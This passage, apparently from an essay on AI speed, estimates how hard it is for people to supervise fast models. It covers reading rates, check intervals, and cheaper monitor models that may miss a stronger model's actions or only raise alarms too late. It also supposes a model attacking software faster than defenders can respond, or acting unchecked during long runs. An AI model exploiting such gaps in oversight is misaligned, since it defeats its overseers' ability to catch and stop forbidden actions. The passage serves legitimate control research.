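Gwern similarly concedes that a somewhat smarter controller can compensate for a lot of lost speed. The argument is therefore strongest where software can act directly and repeatedly, such as in electronic markets. Steinhardt gives the example of hacking. A model could develop and test attacks on its own copy of a program without waiting for anyone, then use them against many targets at once. Defenders who rely on people to read alerts and approve repairs would be slower at each step. But defenders can automate too, so the result depends on the difference in speed between the two sides and on who finds the important flaws.

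### Supervising a system that outpaces its readers

People already can't read everything a model writes. In one hour, a single copy of a model running at 50 tokens per second produces about 135,000 words, which take 7.5 hours to read at 300 words per minute. At 750 tokens per second, an hour of output takes more than 110 hours to read.

Supervisors can check results and major decisions, as managers usually do with colleagues, instead of reading every word. Software tests can check some work automatically. How often a person has to step in depends on how long the system can work reliably without help.

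Steinhardt guesses that a 2030 model could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it. If that means three eight-hour days, a model running at five times human speed would need a check every 4.8 hours, and one running at 125 times human speed would need a check in less than 12 minutes. A person supervising even a few of the faster models would have little time for anything else. They could make the models wait for approval, which would waste much of their speed, or let them continue unchecked.

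A commenter on Steinhardt's forecast expects this limit to be short-lived, and thinks a system that can reliably work for a day on many kinds of task will soon learn to work for weeks or months. Operators would then no longer need to rescue systems that get stuck, but they would still need to find out whether a system was doing something they would have forbidden. Longer unsupervised runs would also give it more time to do so.

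Other models could do much of the checking. Dean assumes that a model costing about a tenth as much to run checks roughly half of the main models' input and output text, using 2–4% of the company's computing power. A monitor can easily keep up because it reads existing text in parallel, as in prefill. But a cheaper monitor may miss what a more capable model is doing, and a person still has to judge the cases it flags. The person has time to do this if the monitor can stop an action before it takes effect, but if it can only raise an alarm, a fast system may have finished by the time someone reads it.
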